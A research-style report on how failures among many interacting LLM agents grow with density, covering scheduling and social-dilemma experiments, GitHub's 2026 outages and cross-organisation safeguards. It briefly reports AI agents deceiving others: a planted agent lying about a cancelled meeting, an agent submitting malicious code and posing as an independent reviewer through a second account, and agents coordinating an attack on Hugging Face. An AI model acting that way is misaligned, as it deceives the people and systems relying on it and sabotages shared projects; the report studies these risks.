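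In some failed runs, agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, and even in 2025 the best models solved almost every consensus task with up to 16 agents. Newer models may do much better in networks of 100 agents.

### Scheduling for different owners

The naming game applies best when the agents' owners don't care which option wins, such as how to write dates. If each company profits from its own standard, it loses money by switching to another company's, and the game leaves out that loss. Flint and colleagues also used only one model in each population, whereas different owners will often use different models.

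Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, came closer to real use by having agents schedule meetings for people with private calendars. They varied the size of the group. A professor's agent had to arrange either one meeting with 1, 3, 5 or 7 teaching assistants, or separate meetings with the same numbers of students. The researchers ran each setting ten times. These are some of the success rates for the group meeting when all the agents were honest:

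| Each agent's conversations | Models | 1 assistant | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | All GPT-5.4 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Kept separate | GPT-5.4 and one Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In one shared context | GPT-5.4 and one Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

When conversations were separate, the professor's agent could not combine what different assistants had told it, and sometimes gave them different times for the same meeting. A shared context removed most of the effect of group size in the mixed groups. It helped less when every agent ran GPT-5.4, where success still fell from 80% with one assistant to 50% with five.

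The separate student meetings became harder partly because the professor's agent usually gave out times on a first-come, first-served basis and turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. More students were also competing for the same free time, which accounts for part of the decline.

Many of the messages were unnecessary. One pair of GPT-5.4 agents exchanged about 160 messages per run to arrange a single meeting, mainly because they kept acknowledging each other after booking it. For group meetings, a shared channel cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 when all agents ran GPT-5.4. But agents on that channel often replied at the same time, before seeing the latest message.

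Chugh and colleagues then replaced one honest agent with a faulty one that replied promptly but kept making excuses. With three assistants on a common channel, success fell from 90% to zero in the GPT-5.4 groups and from 90% to 30% in the mixed ones. The effect did not change consistently with group size, but every group had exactly one faulty agent. In practice, larger groups are more likely to include one. If 5% of agents are faulty, the chance that a random group contains at least one is 14% for a group of 3 and 92% for a group of 50. The researchers had not told the agents how many people the meeting needed, so a quorum rule might prevent much of the harm.

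A quorum would not stop agents from acting on lies. When one agent falsely said that another commitment had been cancelled, GPT-5.4 agents acted on the claim in every run. The attack worked in 20% to 30% of runs with the mixed models, but the researchers had refined it on GPT-5.4.

### A town economy with 100 agents

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed LLM agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses. The researchers had planned to vary the number of agents but dropped that test, so all 91 runs used 100 agents.

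When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but total wages were only 3% higher, which could be due to chance. Owners changed 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices. In another test, 20 agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held 96.7% of the money almost two weeks later.

This may not have been an interaction failure, because an owner who never adjusts prices would behave the same way in a town with no other agents. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were partly rigid by design. The study suggests that LLM agents may respond to a changed market very differently from people, but it provides no evidence about density.

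Failed invitations to talk did resemble a crowding problem. About 95% to 97% of invitations failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. Agents received the same error thousands of times and kept sending invitations, so they had nothing like the back-off rule that makes senders on a congested network wait before retrying.

### Voluntary cooperation in larger groups

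In a social dilemma, each agent gains by contributing less or taking more, but everyone loses if they all do. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three such games with up to 256 players. In the first, players decide whether to contribute to a public good. In the second, they avert a disaster if at least half contribute. In the third, they harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

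The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in words and then turn them into code. Some prompts favoured the group's welfare ("collective") and others the player's own ("selfish"). The code ran without further calls to a model, which made large groups affordable.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. The population stayed the same, but users played in groups of either 4 or 64. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results were:

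| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Regrowing resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total score to 100% for the best. Varying how strongly users favoured successful strategies changed the exact results, but larger groups remained riskier.

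In the public-good game, the payoffs explain part of the decline. Each contributed point is doubled and divided equally among all players, so a contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Any kind of agent therefore has a stronger incentive to be selfish in the larger group. To isolate the effect of size, an experiment would have to keep the contributor's own return constant.

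Copying also favours cooperation more in small groups. If half of all users are collective, 1 in 16 random groups of four will contain only collective users, and these groups can score well enough for others to imitate them. A random group of 64 will almost never contain only collective users.

Large groups could cooperate when every member used a collective strategy. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies managed the regrowing resource well at every group size. Gemini's did well in groups of 4 but achieved only half the possible welfare in groups of 64. A model that cooperates in a small test may therefore fail in a larger group even if it isn't told to be selfish.

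The games most closely resemble a service shared by assistants that work for strangers and cannot negotiate with each other. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sign contracts, build reputations or exclude partners that behave badly, but the simulation allowed none of this. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations, communication channels and limits on what agents can do. Communication alone may not be enough, since the scheduling agents could message one another freely and still usually did worse in larger groups.

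## Projecting to widespread LLM agent deployment

Experiments with LLM agents rarely use more than a few hundred live agents at once, but far more are deployed. Nobody knows how many, because the operators of websites and code hosts can count requests and proposed changes but not the agents behind them. These counts are still useful because density depends on how active agents are as well as how many there are.

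### Automated traffic on the web

In June 2026, bots overtook people on Cloudflare's network, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, bots made 57.6% of the requests Cloudflare counted.

Much of this traffic comes from crawlers and other bots that are not LLM agents. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* reports that non-AI bots already requested more web pages than people did at the start of 2025, and that AI bots averaged only 4.2% of web page requests that year. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, call the crossover a threshold for "agent traffic". Yet they report that in June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers with a known purpose were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Training crawlers can overload a website, but they only copy pages.

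Fortune (2026) gives separate figures for agents that click links and fill in forms, using data from HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against bots. Traffic from these agents grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, while traffic from scrapers grew about sevenfold. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic, so agents that take actions accounted for less than a third. The 80-fold increase could be a small amount of traffic if it started from a very small base.

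Request counts are also an imperfect measure of load, because a request that starts a database search can use much more of a server's resources than a request for a stored page, which uses almost none.

### Agent-written code on GitHub

The code-hosting site GitHub publishes figures that are closer to what a projection needs. The table combines GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) and April 2026 update, the latest totals, which Willison (2026) reported from GitHub's October conference, and the agent figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A commit is a saved set of changes to a project.

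| Per month | Earlier figure | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 43 million (2025 average) | 220 million |
| Commits | 1.4 billion (peak by April 2026) | 7.38 billion |
| New repositories | 20 million (peak by April 2026) | 30.3 million |
| Pull requests that began as an agent's draft | About 18 million (March 2026) | 110 million |
| Those drafts as a share of pull requests | 17% (March 2026) | Over 40% |

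These shares imply that other pull requests also rose from about 90 million in March to about 160 million in September. Agents' drafts therefore account for a little over half of the growth. Some of these drafts fall outside the definition of an agent's work, because a person may have revised and approved them before anyone else saw them.

Commit growth rates depend heavily on the starting figure. GitHub's 2025 report gives a total of nearly 1 billion commits for that year, whereas WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), which drew on a collaboration with GitHub, gives close to 5 billion. The latest monthly total is about 90 times the 2025 monthly average by the lower count and 18 times by the higher one. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes the one-year increase as sixfold.

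Outside estimates of the agents' share are lower than GitHub's. *Agent Trends* (2026) found signs of an agent in 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October. AI World reports that the share in a million critical open-source repositories rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. GitHub can also count private projects and agents that leave no public mark, but it sells a coding agent, so it benefits if agents look popular.

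Activity on GitHub has grown faster than the number of projects. It had about 630 million projects in autumn 2025 and probably gained another 200 to 250 million (32–40%) in the following year. Merged pull requests increased fivefold, so the average project now merges three to four times as many. By the pair-counting rule, collisions should increase wherever agents work on the same code. But the average includes many dormant projects, and agents working alone in new repositories cannot collide with each other.

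### Failures that grew with volume

In October 2025, GitHub set out to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it was planning for 30 times its scale at the time and named agents as the main reason. A pull request can use code storage, automated tests, search, permissions, notifications and several databases, so extra pull requests add load to many systems at once.

Three of the five incidents that GitHub (2026) reported for August began in services already close to their limits. The largest, on 17 August, lasted almost eight hours. Traffic reached a new peak, and a helper program that passes network requests to a service hit its limit. A wrongly configured rule prevented the program from starting more copies of itself. Requests backed up and overwhelmed several machines that spread traffic across servers, so users could no longer log in reliably.

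Repeated requests then made the overload worse. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes GitHub's figures for the service that issues Copilot access tokens, which normally received 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second. Slow replies triggered a bug that made the code editor VS Code keep repeating failed requests, and traffic rose to between 70,000 and 100,000 a second. The early internet collapsed in a similar way when computers resent packets that were still waiting in a queue.

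Fedorov (2026), in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, described the outage as a capacity failure and noted that monthly commits had doubled since April. LLM agents probably contributed much of that growth, but the repeated requests came from a bug in ordinary software. Agents that retry carelessly could also send repeated requests, as those in the simulated town did when the platform rejected their invitations.

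On 6 August, a routine update briefly took some servers out of use, and the traffic they had been handling overloaded the rest. Machines that run automated jobs then kept trying to start jobs that were no longer valid, so the backlog made itself worse. On 26 August, a burst of activity overwhelmed an already busy database. Engineers had to limit incoming work by hand, and at first they set the limit too high.

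Volume does not explain every failure. On 23 April, a software fault caused some merges to undo earlier changes, which affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub thinks a botnet probably overloaded its search system on 27 April. Two of the August incidents began with outages at outside suppliers.

Open-source maintainers face a different shortage, that of time to review proposals. Willison quotes Jannis Leidel, who announced in March that Jazzband, a group of Python projects, would close. Jazzband had let every member change its code, which Leidel considered unsafe with so many AI-generated proposals arriving. Leidel wrote that only one in ten of these proposals met project standards, and that the curl software project had ended its rewards for bug reports after fewer than 5% proved valid.

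AI World, by contrast, found that the share of pull requests rejected in critical projects fell as agents submitted more of them. Both accounts can be true. If agents submit five times as many pull requests and the rejection rate halves, maintainers still reject two and a half times as many, and they also have to review the ones they accept.

### What to measure for each mechanism

A forecast of the number of agents is not enough to predict failures, because each mechanism depends on a different quantity.

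| Mechanism | Quantity to estimate | When wider deployment raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting edits | Edits per object, and how strongly agents favour the same objects | Agents join existing projects instead of starting their own |
| Overload | Peak demand relative to capacity | Capacity grows later than demand |
| Crowding | Correlation between agents, and any bias they share | A few models and prompts dominate |
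| Spreading disturbances | Further reactions that each reaction sets off | More agents act directly on one another's output |
| Fast feedback | Speed and volume of reactions, relative to slower participants | Agents replace the people who would have absorbed a shock |
| Collusion on prices | Number of sellers, and the share that use similar software | Adoption rises faster than the number of sellers |

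Some of these quantities are already measurable. GitHub could report how many pull requests are open at once in each repository and how often they conflict. Correlation between agents is harder to estimate because it requires knowing which model each agent uses and how different agents react to the same information.

Avoiding overload depends as much on when new capacity arrives as on total capacity. GitHub's monthly commits doubled in about four months, between April and August. If demand kept doubling at that rate and new hardware took a year to install, an operator would have to order enough now for eight times its present demand.

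Companies' forecasts are weak evidence about how fast demand will grow. In March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expected bots to overtake people at the end of 2027, but they did so in June 2026. In April GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, calculated that the site would receive 14 billion commits in 2026 if growth stayed linear, though he predicted that it would not. By autumn, commits were arriving fast enough to exceed that total in two months. These estimates were too low, but companies that sell agents, or protection against them, also have reasons to exaggerate.

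### A tenfold increase under three assumptions

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. A company has 100 agents that each make 20 edits a day, spread evenly over 50,000 files. They share a test server that has room for 60 agents at a time, and at any moment each agent independently has a 50% chance of needing it. The company then expands to 1,000 agents.

| Case | Colliding edits per day | Colliding edits per day, divided by agents | Chance that the server is overloaded |
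|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 40 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 1,000 agents, same files and server | 4,000 | 4 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 agents, ten times the files and server capacity | 400 | 0.4 | Almost 0% |
| The same, but the agents are more alike | 10,000 | 10 | About 27% |

In the last case, half of all edits go to the most popular 1% of files, and the correlation between any two agents' requests for the server is 0.1.

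If files and server capacity stay fixed, collisions increase a hundredfold and the server can handle only about 12% of requests. If both grow tenfold, the collision rate per agent stays the same and overload nearly disappears. But if the agents are similar to each other, collisions are more frequent than if the company had added no files, and the server is overloaded about a quarter of the time despite having 20% more capacity than average demand requires.

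The last row depends on how much more alike the agents become. A company could measure this before expanding by giving a sample of its agents the same tasks and checking how often they choose the same files or request the server at the same time.

GitHub falls between the second and third rows. It has added a lot of computing capacity, but the number of repositories has grown more slowly than the amount of work done in them.

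### Whether complexity grows exponentially

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that interactions among AI agents can produce harmful behaviour that nobody programmed, and suggests that complexity may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Whether it does depends on what one counts:

| Agents | Pairs | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
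| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each new agent, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly. The number of possible system states also grows exponentially. If each agent can be in one of two states, 20 agents have over a million possible combinations, which makes it very hard to test them all before deployment.

Failures need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, even though the number of possible groups does, because most of those groups never form and most combinations do no harm. In a fully connected network, the number of paths that internet routers could try grows even faster than exponentially, yet the measured instability of the older routing system has barely risen. In the experiments that varied the number of LLM agents, failure rates sometimes stayed flat and sometimes rose, but no experiment established exponential growth.

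Failures can still grow exponentially over time if adoption does. Agents' drafts on GitHub increased sixfold between March and September, doubling about every ten weeks. If collisions grew with the square of the number of drafts, as the number of possible pairs roughly does, they would double about every five weeks.

### Competing expectations

Researchers who expect serious trouble emphasise how many mechanisms could operate at once. Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors:

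- Information asymmetries: agents know different things and may have reasons to mislead one another.
- Network effects: errors spread through connections, and similar agents fail together.
- Selection pressures: competition or training favours harmful behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: reactions feed on one another, in cycles or sudden shifts.
- Commitment problems: agents cannot make promises that others trust, or they make threats that they then carry out.
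- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers exploit links between agents or use many agents at once.

Network effects and destabilising dynamics have the most direct evidence from older systems, including routing and the flash crash, while emergent agency has much less. The list of mechanisms can be used to check whether a projection has left one out, but it does not give the probability of any of them.

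*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that agents will form a vast, unplanned economy closely connected to the human one, so a shock in either could spread to the other. It proposes designing some agent markets in advance, for instance with auctions that divide scarce resources fairly. Such markets would address overload more directly than they would address conflicts over shared code.

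The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, is more cautious. It treats interactions between agents as a source of additional risk, but finds that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. The GitHub outages add some evidence about overload, but little about collusion or disturbances that pass between many companies' agents.

### The case that engineering will adapt

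The best argument for optimism is that the owner of an overloaded resource usually has both a reason and the means to fix it. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reports that GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores by August, and Tom's Hardware gives a later figure of 4 million. GitHub also added overload protection to its code storage, which allowed it to handle 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78%.

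The number of incidents did not rise with the load. GitHub had ten in April, its July report lists eight, and there were five in August and two in September. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counts eight in October. April had about seven incidents per billion commits and October had about one, if the autumn commit total is typical of October.

These counts leave out severity. The five incidents in August lasted 33 hours in total, and several affected many services at once. Most of GitHub's incidents also have mixed causes, so their number doesn't measure interaction failures. Still, a simple prediction that outages rise with activity would have been badly wrong.

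Earlier systems adapted too. Engineers made internet senders slow down when they lost packets, and this remedy kept working as the network grew. Wikipedia moved its language links to a shared database, which removed the source of the conflict.

But the remedies came after the damage. Fixing problems afterward works reasonably well when failures are frequent, visible and easy to recover from, because engineers learn from each one what to repair, but it works poorly when even one failure would be unacceptable. It also takes time. Jacobson and Karels published their remedy for congestion about two years after the collapse of 1986, while agents' drafts on GitHub increased sixfold in six months.

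Adaptation can also mean giving up what people used to share. Jazzband, which had open membership, shut down. Other measures protect a service by making it less available. Willison reports that in April 2026 GitHub tightened its usage limits for Copilot and stopped accepting new subscribers to its individual plans, because long sessions with several agents used far more computing power than it had planned for.

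### How small failures could become a catastrophe

Frequent small failures do not by themselves make a catastrophe likely. What matters is whether each failure tends to cause others. Suppose that each one causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below one, a single fault leads on average to this many failures, including itself:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If each failure directly causes an average of *R* further failures, the average chain, including the original fault, contains 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when *R* is 0.9 and 100 when *R* is 0.99. When *R* is 1 or more, a chain may continue until nothing is left for it to reach. An operator who counted only the original faults would see no change as *R* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the average chain would contain five times as many failures. Nobody has measured *R* for LLM agents that work across several organisations.

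Backup arrangements could raise *R*. If four equal model providers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, automatically switching its customers' agents to the other three would push each of those to about 107% of capacity. The backup that protects each customer would then spread the failure to every provider. If the four had been running at 70%, the remaining three would reach about 93% and could cope. With *n* equal providers, the rest can absorb one failure only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity, which is 75% for four. GitHub's servers failed in this way on 6 August, although they all belonged to one company.

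A catastrophe would require several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many organisations depend on one service | Strong: the August outage disrupted users around the world |
| Agents react to a problem in the same way | Strong in experiments with LLM agents, and the VS Code bug shows it in ordinary deployed software |
| The reactions spread across many organisations | Shown for trading programs and internet routing, but not for LLM agents |
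| People cannot stop the failure in time | Plausible where agents act quickly, but people ended every outage described here |
| The harm is severe and lasting | No example from these overloads |

The fourth step has received too little attention. Hochstein notes that GitHub's engineers changed one of the faulty retry rules through a pull request, and the outage had disrupted pull requests, among other services. If the tools for repairing a system depend on that system, a failure can outlast its original cause. Agents could make this worse if companies came to rely on them for repairs and the agents needed the failed service.

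The last step depends mainly on what agents control. An outage at a code host delays work, most of which can resume afterwards. A similar failure among agents that move money, run a power grid or dispatch ambulances could cause irreversible harm. The mechanism might be no more complicated than the one at GitHub, but the result would depend on whether the operators had kept a way to run the service without agents.

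Agents could also cause failures by coordinating deliberately, as in the July incident at OpenAI that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Reducing overload would not prevent this, so it needs separate safeguards.

### Safeguards across organisations

A company can slow down or switch off its own agents, but not anyone else's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as they might in a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

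This distinction helps explain why safeguards that work in one place can fail elsewhere. Cursor could reorganise its swarm because it ran every agent. Stock exchanges can pause trading because firms must accept their rules to trade. Wikipedia's approval process worked for declared bots but offers less protection against undeclared LLM agents from the open web. Reid and colleagues argue that as agents cross more organisational boundaries, controls depend more on shared agreements and public infrastructure. They identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but do not recommend particular policies.

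One gap they identify is the lack of standards for agent identity. A reliable identity would link each agent to a responsible operator. Websites could then limit an operator's total activity, however many accounts it uses, and people could better judge whether two agents are independent. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, which Willison describes, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. The attempt failed, but an identity linked to the operator could have immediately exposed the connection between the two accounts.

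Weiss and colleagues want crawlers to identify themselves and declare their purpose in a way that websites can verify. More than a third of the crawler activity they measured came from bots that mix several purposes, so a website could not infer a visitor's purpose from its identity alone. Identification would not prevent honest agents from crowding the same resource, and it can reduce privacy. A standard that only well-behaved operators follow would also miss many of the agents that cause trouble. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells tools that enforce such rules.

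Rate limits have the most direct evidence because they prevent demand from exceeding capacity. To do this, they must apply to total demand and not just to each agent. GitHub's experience on 26 August shows that the limit must also be low enough to protect the weakest component. GitHub has since planned an automatic circuit breaker that reduces incoming work when its database shows signs of stress.

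What agents do after a refusal matters just as much. Tsai quotes a comment by Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who worked on overload protection at Google, who argued that services should reject their least important traffic first and that a rejection should make the client slow down instead of trying again. A company's engineers can build this into all of its own clients, but getting different companies to do it requires a shared rule, and an operator that ignores the rule may get more than its share of a service's capacity. The service can block such an operator if it can recognise all of the operator's agents. Rate limits do little to stop agents that collude on prices or slowly merge incompatible code.

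Incident reports help other organisations learn from a failure without repeating it. GitHub's August report is a good model in some respects, since it explains the cause of each incident, the response and the planned repairs. Hochstein objects that such reports concentrate on preventing a repeat of the last failure and give too little attention to how responders can handle a new one. During the August outage, engineers relied on general tools, such as blocking selected requests and moving traffic between regions, which would also help in unforeseen failures.

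Reports of interaction failures would be more useful for projection if they included the number of active agents, total demand and capacity, and how many agents ran the same model. Researchers could then compare failure rates at different densities. They would also need data from periods without failures, to see how often the same conditions caused no trouble. Companies may be reluctant to publish these figures because they reveal a service's volume of business and its weaknesses. A regulator or an industry body could collect them in confidence and publish totals, but for agents that meet on the open web, someone would first have to decide which organisation is responsible for reporting.
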